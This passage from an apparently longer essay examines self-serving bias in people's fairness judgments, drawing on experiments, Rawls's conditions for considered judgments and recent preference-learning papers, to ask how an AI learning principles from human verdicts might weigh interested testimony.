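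### Helping one's own side or hurting the other

If a left-wing participant gives less to right-wing participants than to left-wing ones, she may do so because she likes her own side or because she dislikes the other. To distinguish these motives, a study needs a neutral group for comparison. *In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* (Abbink and Harris, 2019) used one in Bangkok in 2010, during a conflict between two political movements, the Red Shirts and the Yellow Shirts. The 466 participants were students who supported the Reds, the Yellows or neither. Each student decided how to divide 15,000 baht, nearly three times the average monthly salary, among the three groups and themselves. Each group had about 20 members, and one student's decision, drawn at random, determined what everyone received.

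In some sessions, the groups had their real names. In others, students saw only the labels A, B and "neither".

| Students | Gave their own side more than the neutral group | Gave the rival side less than the neutral group |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow Shirts | 66% | 52% |
| Red Shirts | 56% | 45% |
| Group A | 58% | 8% |
| Group B | 54% | 5% |

Most students given an arbitrary group label favoured their own side, usually by a small amount, but they rarely penalised the other side. Students from rival political groups did both. Abbink and Harris note that most earlier studies had not found people penalising the other side, possibly because few of those studies involved groups in open conflict. Self-interest explains little of the pattern, because a student received only about a twentieth of whatever she gave her own group and would have earned far more by giving the money directly to herself.

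Many did exactly that. The most common choice was to keep everything. The second most common, which 31 students made, was to give 25% to each group and keep 25%. Each group's share was for about 20 people, so the student kept 3,750 baht and left the others with less than 200 each. As with Ana and Ben's choice between equal payments and equal final amounts, whether this split is equal depends on what you compare, in this case the shares or the amount each person gets.

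Loyalty may also change which principle people apply within their own group. *Equity versus Equality* (Konow, Saijo and Akai, 2020) reports an experiment in which people divided money that they or others had earned by working. Spectators favoured equity. Stakeholders who shared money with an anonymous partner chose divisions between equity and equality. Those who had met and talked to their partners shared still more equally with them, and behaved more selfishly towards people outside the group. The pattern was similar across groups of participants and did not depend much on culture.

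Favouritism is harder to detect when people apply different principles of fairness within their group and between groups. A supervisor who divides a bonus equally within her own team but by output between teams is applying a defensible principle each time, so an AI that examined only one of the decisions would find nothing wrong with it. The difference may not be bias, however, since many people think that friends and colleagues should share more equally than strangers.

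### Natives and immigrants in the United Kingdom

People often attribute native-born citizens' reluctance to share welfare with immigrants to favouritism, but self-interest could also explain it, because natives have usually paid into the system for longer and so benefit from a rule that rewards contributions. Dezső and Koch (2024) separated these two explanations in *Self-serving redistributive preferences among natives and immigrants in the UK* by making the contributor's role independent of where people were born.

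The participants were 344 natives and 344 immigrants, recruited online. Everyone did the same easy picture-labelling task, part of it unpaid. In each pair, a lottery then chose one person, the contributor, whose unpaid work would count as the source of £1.60 for the two to divide. Each participant went through this four times, once in each role with a partner born in the UK and once in each role with a partner born abroad. The possible divisions lay on either side of an even split, in steps worth 4p to the person choosing.

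Both natives and immigrants took more than half whichever role they had, and they took slightly more when they were contributors. The partner's origin made almost no difference. If anything, natives took a little less when paired with an immigrant than with another native. Participants might have wanted to appear unprejudiced, and the sums were small, but the sample was large enough to detect even modest favouritism.

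Contributors also took no extra share when taking more than half cost their partner twice what the contributor gained. They seem to have used their contribution as an excuse only when the harm to their partner was moderate.

Participants also predicted how an impartial group of UK residents would divide the money, and earned a bonus for accuracy. They expected this group to give them more than half when they were contributors, and to split the money evenly when they were not. Dezső and Koch interpret this as people switching between equity and equality to suit themselves.

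The study's own figures make this interpretation less certain. The 320 spectators surveyed gave the contributor an average of 0.12 steps more than half, which left the noncontributor 0.12 steps below half. Someone who predicted the spectators perfectly would therefore have changed her answer by 0.24 steps between the roles, and participants changed theirs by about 0.23. If participants' predictions were biased, they were slightly too high in both roles, by less than a penny.

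Immigrants expected the spectators to give them less when their partner was a native, but the spectators showed no such discrimination. So a group's beliefs about how others treat it can be wrong even when they don't favour the group. Those beliefs may still be reasonable, since people who have faced discrimination elsewhere have grounds to expect it again.

Nationality or origin had weak effects here and in Constance, while political rivalry had strong effects in Constance and Bangkok. An AI that discounted people's verdicts based on their nationality could easily correct for a bias that isn't there and miss a larger bias between political opponents.

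### Students judging what graduates earn

A larger and more recent study, *Fairness Evaluations of Higher Education Graduates' Earnings* (Zamberlan, Galos and colleagues, 2025), surveyed 15,759 students in Germany. Each student saw the real average starting salaries in two fields, chosen at random from five, and rated how justified the difference was. The averages ranged from €35,000 a year in the humanities to €53,000 in medicine.

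When neither field was their own, 26% of participants called the pay difference unjustified. The share was 13% when their own field was the better paid of the two and 42% when it was the worse paid.

The effect appeared only when a student's own field was in the comparison. When students judged two other fields, Zamberlan and colleagues found no significant difference between those from well-paid and badly paid subjects. Students who chose well-paid fields may mind inequality less in general, but this result means that such a tolerance can't explain much of the effect. Self-interest, loyalty and experience could all have contributed. A humanities student expects to earn a humanities salary, may identify with the subject and knows how much work it involves.

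Women called the pay differences between fields unjustified about twice as often as men (33% against 17%). Women are more likely to study badly paid subjects, but part of the gap remained after the researchers controlled for this. When the student's own field was the worse paid, about half of the women objected, compared with just over 30% of the men. Women also objected more often when neither field was theirs, so an AI that attributed every difference between men's and women's judgments to self-interest would misread this one.

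The effect of a student's own field was weak or absent when the other field was medicine, even though the pay differences were not small. Medicine paid €18,000 more than the humanities, but only 5% of students called that difference "not at all justified", compared with 22% for the €8,000 difference between economics and the humanities. Most students seem to agree on why doctors should earn more, which leaves less room for self-interest to affect their judgment. This fits the claim that the bias depends on ambiguity, although the survey was not designed to test it.

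### How far interest drives political opinion

The German students' verdicts followed their interests closely, but political scientists have long doubted that people's opinions generally do. In *The Role of Self-Interest in Social and Political Attitudes* (1991), David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed research that compared people directly affected by a policy with people who were not. They defined self-interest narrowly, as a fairly immediate effect on the material well-being of a person or their family. Self-interest in this sense made little or no difference to opinions on most issues. For example, white parents whose children faced busing to desegregated schools opposed busing hardly more than other white people did. Party, ideology and racial attitudes predicted opinions much better. The main exceptions were cases where the stakes were large and obvious, such as homeowners voting on their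 property taxes.

The German survey resembles those exceptions because it showed students a salary next to the name of their own field. People may be much less biased by an interest that nobody has pointed out to them.

Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban disagreed with the general conclusion in *Self-Interest Is Often a Major Determinant of Issue Attitudes* (2017). They argued that the usual definition of self-interest leaves out much of what people have at stake. A policy can affect someone's social standing, sexual freedom or chances in competition with other groups without changing next year's income. A gay man has an interest in laws against discrimination even if he never loses a job. When they counted these interests, they found many large differences of opinion between people who stood to gain from a policy and those who stood to lose.

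They also objected to the common practice of comparing only people with the same party and ideology. Suppose that poorer people are 10 percentage points more likely than richer people to support a tax on wealth, and that 8 of those points arise because being poor led some of them to join the left. Comparing poorer and richer people within each party will show a difference of only 2 points, so interest will seem hardly to matter. But if people join the left for other reasons that happen to go with being poor, such as having left-wing parents, ignoring party exaggerates the effect of interest. Survey data alone usually can't show which is happening.

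Weeden and Kurzban's broader definition of self-interest captures stakes that a question about money would miss, but it makes the causes harder to separate. A black American who supports laws against discrimination may want their protection, feel loyal to other black Americans, or know from experience how common discrimination is. A survey would show the same difference between groups in all three cases. Opinions about policy are also not quite the same as judgments of fairness, since a homeowner can consider a property tax fair and still vote against it.

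If Sears and Funk are right, an AI will usually learn little from a teacher's income about how her judgments lean, and more from her party. If Weeden and Kurzban are right, her party may itself be partly a result of her interests, and to identify her stake the AI would also need to ask how a policy would affect her standing, her family life and the groups she competes with.

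## Whether an AI should discount interested verdicts

Even if an AI knew exactly what each teacher stood to gain, it would still have to decide what to do with the verdicts of people who have a stake. Courts treat such people in two ways. A judge who owns shares in a company may not decide a case against it, but the company may argue its side. The night worker who wants a larger bonus for her shift resembles the judge in some respects and the company in others.

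### Rawls's conditions for a sound judgment

The classic case for discounting comes from Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between conflicting interests. He proposed collecting judgments on particular cases from suitable people under suitable conditions, then looking for principles that would lead anyone who applied them to the same judgments. An AI that derives principles from verdicts does something very similar.

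Rawls called the suitable people *competent judges*. They need

- normal intelligence, but no more than that;
- knowledge of how the world works and of the facts of the case;
- a reasonable temperament, which means that they look for reasons on both sides, will change their minds, and try to allow for their own prejudices;
- an understanding of the interests in conflict, from experience or imagination, and a readiness to weigh each interest as carefully as if it were their own.

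Even a competent judge can judge badly on a particular day, so Rawls also set conditions for considered judgments. In his 1951 version, a judgment qualifies only if

- the judge is safe from any consequences of the decision, such as punishment;
- the judge does not stand to gain from it "in any immediate and personal way";
- the conflict is real and not hypothetical;
- the judge has looked into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to state their side;
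- the judge feels certain;
- competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way;
- the judge did not reach the decision by consciously applying an ethical principle.

Rawls justified the first two conditions on the grounds that fear and partiality are known obstacles to justice. The last condition keeps the test from being circular. If a judge used equity to decide that Ben should get $70, her decision can't count as evidence for equity.

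*A Theory of Justice* (1971) has a shorter list of conditions. In *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, Edward (2022) quotes the passage where Rawls sets aside judgments people make when they are hesitant, upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain one way or the other. Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022) note in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough* that the book no longer mentions competent judges explicitly. The later conditions they list also omit the ban on hypothetical cases. Most people who teach an AI would fail that condition, since they judge made-up cases.

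The rule about gain is hard to apply to the stakes described in the last two sections. The 1951 wording excludes the night worker at the factory but not the night nurse at a distant hospital, whose only stake is in the principle. Extending the rule to stakes of that kind would exclude nearly everyone.

### The debunking argument

Rawls's rule is a precaution, but *debunking* arguments offer a more direct reason for discounting. They undermine a belief by explaining how people came to hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one from Peter Singer. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it killed one person instead of several, but would not push someone off a footbridge to stop it. Singer attributes the difference to emotional responses that evolved when people could kill each other only at close quarters, and concludes that the difference has no moral significance.

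A debunking argument against the night worker's verdict might go like this:

1. If she had worked days, she would have said that the day shift should get more.
2. What is fair between the shifts does not depend on which one she works.
3. So her verdict depends on her shift and not on what is fair.
4. A verdict that does not depend on what is fair is no evidence of what is fair.
5. So an AI should give her verdict no weight.

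Even if every step of the argument is right, her verdict may still be true. A completely selfish worker who demands more for the night shift is correct if the night shift deserves more. The AI would have no reason to believe either her verdict or its opposite.

The third step is too strong, because a verdict can depend on both a person's stake and the merits. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still shows who is heavier. In the Messick and Sentis experiment, subjects' roles affected the amounts they gave, but subjects in both roles gave more for ten hours' work than for seven. This is a reason to correct for the stake rather than discard the verdict.

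The first step may also be false of a particular person. Some of Konow's dictators were fair even when their own money was at stake. An AI can't tell from a teacher's role and its average effect whether her verdict would have been different in another role.

A verdict that goes against the judge's interest can be especially informative. Suppose the AI starts with a 50% probability that the night shift deserves more, and that a night worker would say it does 90% of the time if this is true and 60% of the time if it isn't. If she says it does, the AI should raise its probability to 60%. But if she says it doesn't, the AI should lower its probability to 20%, a change three times as large. An AI that gave all stakeholders' verdicts the same low weight would waste some of its best evidence.

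### What the people affected know

Moving the night worker to the day shift would change her stake, and she would also lose her first-hand knowledge of night work. If her verdict changed because she lost that knowledge, the change would not show that her original verdict was biased.

*Standpoint theory*, which comes mainly from feminist philosophy, holds that people in a subordinate position can know things about a social arrangement that people above them tend to miss. Rawls's 1951 conditions for judges partly support this view. His first test of whether a judge understands an interest is how far she has experienced it herself. The night worker meets this condition better than any spectator could, but she fails the condition that a judge not stand to gain from the verdict. Rawls allows judges to use imagination where they lack experience, but a spectator who wants to imagine night work accurately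 will probably have to ask someone who does it.

One reply is that the AI can take its facts from the night worker and its verdict from someone else. This works for things that others can check, such as car accidents on the way home. It works less well for judging how bad something is. A spectator who reads that a woman rarely sees her children may underestimate what that means to her, while she may exaggerate it, and there is no record to check either of them against. She may also select facts that favor her side, as unions and school boards in Pennsylvania did when they listed comparable districts.

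Standpoint theory also supports interested verdicts less than it may seem to. It attributes special knowledge to people in subordinate positions, not to everyone with something to gain, so it doesn't support a factory owner who thinks bonuses should be small. Its defenders usually add that people acquire this knowledge by thinking critically about their position, not just by being in it.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath (2010) defend the interested verdict itself as well as the facts behind it. Their example, which Edward quotes, is the judgment that a person of colour should not receive less consideration because of being a person of colour. This judgment is very much in the interest of people of colour, so Rawls's rule seems to require them to set it aside when they work out their principles. Kelly and McGrath think this would be a mistake, because a person of colour has very good reason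 to believe the judgment, regardless of what she gains if it is true.

Edward replies on Rawls's behalf that she can leave it out without losing anything. She could start from other cases in which she has less at stake, such as a university that fires one employee for his weight and another for his tattoo when neither affects the job. Any principle that explains why those dismissals are wrong should also rule out discrimination by skin colour, so she would reach the same principle.

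This works only if the other cases contain everything that matters. Edward acknowledges a worry that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they need explicit rules against it, and a principle derived from judgments about tattoos would not include such rules. People have often accepted equality as a general principle without applying it to everyone. An AI that learned from the cases of weight and tattoos would still have to recognise skin colour as a case of the same kind.

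The example shows how Rawls's rule differs from the debunking argument. Many white people make the same judgment about discrimination, and a person of colour who makes it would probably still do so if she were white. The first step of the debunking argument is then false, so the argument gives no reason to doubt her. Rawls's rule excludes her judgment anyway, because its only test is whether she stands to gain. An AI would do better to ask whether the stake affected the verdict, although that is much harder to find out.

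### Claims and permissible partiality

When the night worker says that her shift should get more, she may be asking for more rather than judging what is fair. Rawls's 1951 paper has a place for such requests, because it treats an interest as a claim that someone puts to a group of competent judges. The judges should presume that every claim deserves to be met, and may refuse or reduce one only because it conflicts with another. The claimant doesn't need to be impartial, because it is the judges' job to weigh partial claims.

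If the night worker is making a claim on her own behalf, an AI that discounts it as an inaccurate judgment of fairness has misunderstood her. Similarly, pensioners' votes on pensions count in full even though pensioners stand to gain. People can have a right to a say in a decision that affects them even if they are poor judges of it.

In four studies, Tyler, Lind and Huo (1999) found that people chose procedures by the material outcome they expected, but afterwards evaluated them by how well they had been treated. None of the studies involved an AI that discounts verdicts, but they suggest that workers who agreed to such a system because they expected a good bonus might still resent it once they learned how little their answers had counted.

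The usual reply is that the AI can consider a person's claim without treating it as evidence of what is fair. It can tell the night worker why it did or didn't give her what she asked for, and still leave her request out when it works out a general principle. But it is hard to know whether she meant that she wanted something or that she thought it was fair, since people use the same words for both. The AI could ask her about each separately.

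Another objection is that people may sometimes be entitled to favour their own side. Imagine two parents outside a burning building who each say that their own child should be rescued first. If they swapped places, each would say the opposite. Yet both may be following the same principle, that parents may put their own children first. The debunking argument would wrongly imply that their verdicts have nothing to do with what is right.

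A better test is whether a person allows others the same partiality. A night worker who fights for her own shift and thinks day workers should fight for theirs is at least consistent. However, being allowed to ask for something doesn't give anyone else a reason to grant it. Firefighters can't decide whom to save by asking which parent loves their child, and a company can't divide a bonus by asking which shift wants it. An AI that divides the bonus is in the company's position, so it has little reason to trust the night worker's figure just because her partiality is permissible.

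Partiality matters more when the AI is learning about friendship or family. If it discarded every judgment in which someone favoured a person close to them, it might conclude that parents owe their own children no more than they owe strangers. Rechnitzer and Schmidt make the related argument that a rule against partial judgments excludes too much and may lose some judgments worth having.

### Who counts as neutral

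Discounting verdicts by stake can also favour whoever has the least to lose. Suppose a town wants to cancel its night bus. This would save each of 10,000 residents $5 a year in taxes and cost each of 100 night workers $1,500 a year in taxi fares. The workers would lose $150,000 a year in total, three times what the residents would save. If the AI weighted each person's verdict in inverse proportion to their stake, a resident's verdict would count 300 times as much as a night worker's, and the AI would probably learn that cancelling the bus is fair.

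The AI could avoid this by comparing the two sides as groups and giving each group the same total weight. But it would first have to notice that both groups have a stake, and a benefit people already have is easy to overlook. If the factory has always divided its bonus evenly, a night worker who wants to change this seems self-interested, while a day worker who wants to keep it seems to be just defending normal practice. Rawls's phrase about gaining "one way or the other" covers both of them, so an AI that followed him consistently would have to treat them alike.

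This bias is harder to correct outside the factory. Most people work during the day, so they benefit from a general principle that an hour's work is worth the same whenever someone does it. They would count as spectators because they have no stake in the factory's bonus, but Neuber's experiment suggests that their interest in the general principle can still influence their verdicts.

Rawls's requirement that competent judges agree could make this worse. Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, points out that considered judgments, as Rawls defined them in 1951, can't vary much between competent judges, because a judgment they disagree on doesn't qualify. The method may therefore justify mainly what people already accept. If nearly everyone thought that night work deserved nothing extra, the night workers' disagreement might never count as a considered judgment, however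 good their reasons.

Alican also objects that the method Rawls presents as objective keeps supporting Rawls's own liberal views. A defender could answer that a good method will favour the right views. Alican replies that whether Rawls's views are right is the question in dispute. Developers who chose an AI's competent teachers would invite the same suspicion if the AI kept agreeing with them.

Correcting verdicts for interest can silence the people most affected, but it can also protect them when they are a minority. Suppose 80 day workers and 20 night workers each skew their figure for the night shift's bonus by $6,000 in their own favour. The average of all 100 verdicts is then $3,600 too low for the night shift, and asking more workers in the same proportions would not change this. Rawls expected individual leanings to cancel out across many judges and many cases. Here they would cancel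 out only if the AI gave the two groups equal weight.

An AI can easily discount interested verdicts too much, though. In 1998 the psychologists Dale Miller and Rebecca Ratner argued that people overestimate how much self-interest influences others. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021) repeated two of their studies with 800 people in the United States and 799 in the United Kingdom, in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*. Participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, by a little under 0.6 standard deviations in each country. They also overestimated how much smokers and non-smokers would differ over smoking policy, by about 0.75 standard deviations in one sample and 0.84 in the other.

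These studies compared people's guesses with what others reported about themselves. If some people failed to realise or admit that money would sway them, the true overestimate is smaller. The studies also measured intentions and policy preferences, not verdicts about fairness, and they don't cast doubt on the experiments in which a randomly assigned role changed those verdicts. But an AI that learned its ideas about human motives from people might well be too suspicious. A correction more than twice the size of the bias leaves a larger error than no correction. If a night worker's stake adds $2,000 to her figure and the AI subtracts $5,000, the result is $3,000 too low.

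### The problem of authority

An AI apparently needs to know what is fair before it can call a verdict biased. But if it already knew what was fair, it wouldn't need teachers. It could easily end up reasoning in a circle. It might decide that the night workers are biased because they ask for more than half of the bonus, and that a half share is fair because this is the answer it gets when it discounts the night workers' verdict.

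In 1951, Rawls recognised that if the agreement of competent judges is to count in favour of a principle, they cannot be defined as those who accept it. He defined them instead by abilities and habits that help people find things out in any field. He contrasted this with ideologies, which reserve the knowledge of justice for a particular race, class or institution. An AI can likewise identify people's stakes from payroll records rather than from what they say. The records show who would gain from a larger night bonus, not whether it would be fair.

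This removes the obvious circularity but not the whole problem, because people disagree about which reasons for a verdict are relevant, and so about what counts as bias. If twenty years on the night shift earns a worker some extra reward, then part of what looks like self-interest in her verdict reflects what she deserves. The AI can't decide how much to discount her verdict without taking some view on whether those years merit extra reward.

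Defenders of reflective equilibrium reply that the view can be provisional. They usually mean *wide* reflective equilibrium, in which a person considers case verdicts and principles together with philosophical arguments and background theories, including psychological ones. Daniels (2010), in *Wide reflective equilibrium and theory acceptance in ethics*, holds that moral justification becomes intractable if a theory contains only judgments and principles and gives the judgments no privileged status. In the wide version, the claim that people with a stake tend to judge in their own favor is one more belief that the AI can test and revise.

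This reply works only if the belief has some support of its own. The encyclopedia describes Daniels's *independence constraint*, which requires background theories to rest at least partly on something other than the judgments that support the principles in question. The AI that called the night workers biased for asking too much breaks this rule. The experiments with randomly assigned roles satisfy it, since they don't assume any particular answer about what is fair.

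Rechnitzer and Schmidt would drop Rawls's conditions as an entry test for judgments. Besides the worry about losing valuable judgments, they argue that selecting judgments in advance can make reflective equilibrium less critical, because the excluded judgments can no longer challenge the rest. They also think the test is unnecessary, since a person can take account of possible bias while adjusting judgments and principles to each other. Anyone who wants such a test also has to justify it, which in their view means using reflective equilibrium without the test.

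Critics doubt that reflective equilibrium can correct bad starting points. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that a person's confidence in a moral belief is no reason to think it credible, so making such beliefs consistent may only produce a consistent fiction. Kelly and McGrath imagine someone who calmly and confidently believes that people must occasionally kill at random. The belief meets Rawls's later conditions, and its holder could keep it by changing every belief that conflicts with it. By contrast, they argue, good scientific methods would correct a scientist who started with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. Ellis and McBrayer (2019) call this the garbage-in, garbage-out objection in *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*.

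Rechnitzer and Schmidt answer that the mere possibility of such a result doesn't discredit the method, and that the belief would be extremely unlikely to survive a full process. This seems right about random killing, which conflicts with almost everything else people believe. Self-serving bias is harder to catch. An AI that learned only from day workers might be told that pay should depend on hours, that the night shift is quieter, and that night workers chose their hours. These claims support each other and the day workers' verdict, so the AI would find no inconsistency to suggest that the verdict was biased.

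Careful thought may not be enough to remove a bias. The encyclopedia cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman, who found that the order and wording of cases influenced professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. The study did not test self-serving bias or a full search for reflective equilibrium, but it gives little reason to expect that reflection would remove self-serving bias.

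The most promising remedy is to start with people whose biases differ. Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* that people need to consider others' judgments to find out how their own social position has influenced them, and that they should seek out experiences that make up for the limits of their own lives. His example is a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of black working-class women. If the AI in the factory also listened to night workers, it would at least discover a conflict, though it would still have to decide how to resolve it.

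Knight discusses Michael DePaul's distinction between conservative and radical versions of the method, which bears on who should have the final say. In the conservative version, a person's initial judgments and levels of commitment settle which revisions to make, and DePaul remarks that perhaps a machine could do the rest. An AI using this version would claim little moral authority of its own, but it would reproduce any bias its teachers held firmly enough. In the radical version, which both DePaul and Knight prefer, a person may change any judgment that no longer seems right on reflection. An AI using this version would rely on its own moral judgment, and its teachers would only advise it.

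Alternatively, the AI could tell teachers why it suspects a bias and let them revise their verdicts themselves. The teachers would keep their authority, but this would work only if they were willing to believe the AI. The participants in Neuber's experiment seem to have been largely unaware of their own bias.

### Four responses to an interested verdict

An AI can do more with a verdict than accept or ignore it. Suppose it has $100,000 to divide between the shifts and asks two people what would be fair. Hana works nights and says the night shift should get $70,000. She mentions that the night crew does maintenance that doesn't appear in the production figures, and that two colleagues have crashed while driving home tired. Ivo works in an office in another town and says $50,000. A plain average would give the night shift $60,000. The table shows, with invented numbers, what could happen under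 four other policies.

| Response | What the AI does | Night shift receives |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude the verdict | Uses only Ivo's figure | $50,000 |
| Lower its weight | Counts Hana's figure a quarter as much as Ivo's | $54,000 |
| Ask again | Has Hana divide $100,000 between a warehouse team that works in a freezer and one that doesn't; she gives the freezer team $60,000, and the AI averages this with Ivo's figure | $55,000 |
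| Keep it as testimony | Sets aside Hana's figure, confirms the maintenance and one crash from company records, and tells Ivo, who changes his answer | $58,000 |

The objection that affected people know things others don't applies most strongly to exclusion. If the AI ignores everything Hana says, nobody considers the maintenance. Exclusion also makes mistakes hard to discover, because the AI no longer has the evidence that could show it was wrong to exclude her. Knight gives another reason against exclusion when discussing hesitant judgments. Suppose someone has ten weakly held judgments that all favour one principle and a single confident judgment that favours another. If she leaves out the weak ones, she will accept the second principle because of one judgment. The same could happen if ten workers from both shifts agreed that night work deserved more and the AI excluded them all because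 they had a stake.

Lowering the weight avoids that result, since ten discounted verdicts can still outweigh one. But the discount is the same whatever the reasons for a verdict. Hana's figure moves the outcome by $4,000 whether she chose it because of the maintenance or because she wants a new car. The outcome also depends heavily on the size of the discount, so overestimating self-interest would do the most damage here. To set the discount, the AI would need to estimate how much of the verdict is due to interest.

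Asking again applies Edward's suggestion about parallel cases. It requires fewer assumptions about Hana's motives than the first two policies, because she supplies the new figure herself. The $10,000 difference between her answers could reflect her stake or a real difference between the two kinds of work, and the AI can ask her about it. If she explains that a freezer worker can warm up after work while a night worker can't easily recover lost sleep, the AI has learned something relevant and shouldn't simply replace her first answer with her second. She still has some interest in the freezer case, since night workers would benefit from a general principle that unpleasant work deserves more.

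The debunking argument is weakest against testimony. The maintenance took place whether or not Hana gains from reporting it, and the AI can check the records. But she may have left out facts that don't help her case, such as longer breaks on the night shift, so the AI should also ask day workers for facts. This policy also gives the final judgment to Ivo, who works days and may give too little weight to a hardship he has never experienced. The worry that comfortable people are mistaken for neutral ones applies here almost as much as to exclusion.

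All four policies treat Hana's answer as information. If it was also a claim, she is owed a response, and the AI could give her the reasons for paying the night shift $58,000 instead of the $70,000 she asked for. She could then point out a mistake in the records or a harm that Ivo had overlooked.

The AI can combine these policies. It makes sense to start with testimony, because a confirmed fact is useful whatever the motives of the person who reported it. The AI can then ask again to find out whether Hana applies the same standard to other people, and give her verdict less weight to allow for any difference that neither the facts nor her explanation accounts for. It should exclude only verdicts that would be the same whatever the facts were. A lawyer whom the night shift hired to argue for a larger bonus will ask for one even if the case is weak, so the figure she names isn't evidence of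 what is fair, though the maintenance records she produces may be.

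## Estimating how much of a verdict is due to interest

To correct Hana's figure for her stake, or to count it for less, an AI needs to know how far the stake has moved it. The usual way to start is to write her verdict as a sum:

*J* = *s* + *p* + *g* + *e*

where

- *J* is the verdict, such as the number of dollars that should go to the night shift;
- *s* is the shared view of the case, the figure that teachers would name on average if none of them had a stake;
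- *p* is the shift that her personal stake causes;
- *g* is the shift that her group's stake causes;
- *e* is noise, everything else that affects her answer, and averages zero across teachers.

This equation has *s* where the equation in the first section had the fair amount, *f*. The AI has only people's judgments of what is fair, so it can at best estimate *s*. If everyone is mistaken in the same way, *s* and *f* differ.

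### Which comparisons identify which term

Suppose night workers say on average that their shift should get $66,000 of the $100,000 bonus. Night workers who will retire before the company pays the bonus, and so won't receive any of it, say $62,000. People outside the company say $60,000. In the model, *s* is therefore $60,000, *g* is $2,000 and *p* is $4,000. But the retiring workers also know more about night work than outsiders do, so some of the $2,000 may come from knowledge rather than bias.

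Comparing people who judge the same case from different roles works best when a lottery assigns the roles, because *e* averages out. A company that draws lots for next month's shifts could ask both groups for their verdicts as soon as they know the result, before either learns anything new about the work. Developers of language models could make a similar comparison. They often train models on people's ratings of answers, and these ratings can favour answers that agree with the views in the question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) predicts that, if raters reward agreement with themselves, this bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers.

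The AI can also compare one teacher's verdicts with and without a stake. This removes the effect of anything constant about her, such as a general liking for equality, so the AI needs fewer teachers. But the comparison can underestimate the bias if her stake still influences her in the second case, as it did for Amasino and colleagues' dictators when they became spectators. Her condition may also change between the two answers. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers how working conditions can change a rater's judgments over time, sometimes for many raters at once. If the AI asks about the bonus at the end of a night shift and about the other case after a holiday, it may mistake the effect of tiredness for self-interest.

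### What the Messick and Sentis figures leave open

In the Messick and Sentis experiment, the $4.95 gap between $35.24 in the 10-hour role and $30.29 in the 7-hour role is the combined effect of the two roles, so it is compatible with many different fair amounts.

| Assumption | Fair amount | Error in the 10-hour role | Error in the 7-hour role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both roles bias people equally | $32.77 | +$2.47 | −$2.48 |
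| Only the 7-hour role biases people | $35.24 | $0 | −$4.95 |
| Only the 10-hour role biases people | $30.29 | +$4.95 | $0 |
| Pay should be exactly proportional to hours | $35.71 | −$0.47 | −$5.42 |
| Pay should be equal | $25.00 | +$10.24 | +$5.29 |

In every row, the first error minus the second is $4.95, so the data can't show which row is right. An AI that took the midpoint would assume that the two biases are the same size. If proportional pay is fair, the midpoint is almost $3 too low, and the people judging in their own favour gave the better answers. In that case, an AI that threw out those answers as self-serving would be left with $30.29, the worse of the two averages.

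Van Avermaet's experiment, in which subjects took their share of a real $7, gives some reason to doubt the assumption of symmetry. As Thompson and Loewenstein describe it, some subjects had done twice as much as the other person on both measures of work, and others half as much. Their average shares were $4.68 and $3.33. These should add up to $7 but add up to $8.01, so subjects in the two roles together took $1.01 too much.

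If an even split was fair, the people who had done more took $1.18 too much, and the others took 17 cents too little. If proportional shares were fair ($4.67 and $2.33), the people who had done more took their fair share to within about a cent, and the others took $1 too much. The choice of standard therefore determines which group looks biased. Some of the excess may also have been open selfishness.

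Instead of assuming symmetry, an AI could use spectators' judgments as the baseline. This assumes that the spectators' own leanings cancel out, which is doubtful if most of them have held the same position in life.

### A bias that every teacher shares

Suppose two companies each need to set a night bonus, and the fair amounts are $60,000 and $40,000. The AI asks three teachers, who all work day shifts and are biased against night workers to different degrees.

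| Teacher | First bonus | Second bonus | True bias | Bias the AI estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jana | $52,000 | $32,000 | −$8,000 | −$2,000 |
| Karl | $54,000 | $34,000 | −$6,000 | $0 |
| Lena | $56,000 | $36,000 | −$4,000 | +$2,000 |

If the AI takes the average verdict as the shared view, it concludes that $54,000 and $34,000 are fair, that Karl is unbiased, and that Lena, who is the least biased of the three, favours night workers. Its model fits all six verdicts perfectly, but so would the true values. More cases, or more teachers who work days, wouldn't help.

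Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove a version of this for the training of language models. Direct preference optimisation, a common training method, makes a model more likely to produce the answers people preferred. *BA-DPO* adds a number for each rater that measures how much that rater favours answers with some declared feature, such as length. If the raters' comparisons overlap enough, they determine the difference between any two raters' biases but not the average bias, because raising everyone's bias and lowering the feature's real value by the same amount changes no prediction. Someone has to choose the average, which the paper calls "a normative decision".

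Their method still works well in tests. In one test with 60 simulated raters who were biased towards answers signed with certain names, ordinary training moved a model from an even balance to producing the favoured kind of name 96% of the time. The new method removed between 81% and 95% of that shift. With 227 real raters who tended to prefer long answers, it removed about half of the increase in length. But by default the method sets the average by keeping the feature as common as it was before training. This gave the right result with the names because the model started out balanced. For a night-work bonus, there may be no balanced starting point. If the AI already thinks that night work deserves nothing extra, the method would preserve that opinion.

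A shared bias also makes agreement less informative. Suppose the AI starts out 50% sure that night workers deserve more, and treats each teacher as independent and right 75% of the time. If five teachers say that night workers don't deserve more, the AI will be 99.6% sure that they don't. But if all five teachers work the day shift, their agreement may be little more evidence than one opinion. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, show that a system which wrongly assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong answer.

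Their alternative is to keep two explanations open, that the answer is right and that the judges share a bias, and look for evidence that would distinguish them. Often this means asking for a fresh answer instead of another check of the existing one. In simulations where repeated checks were unreliable, this reduced losses by 4.65% on average compared with a method that tracked correctness and bias separately. The gain was modest, and a fresh answer helps only if the bias affects it differently. After hearing from five day-shift workers, the AI would probably learn more from one night-shift worker than from a sixth day-shift worker.

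### Why behaviour does not separate values from biases

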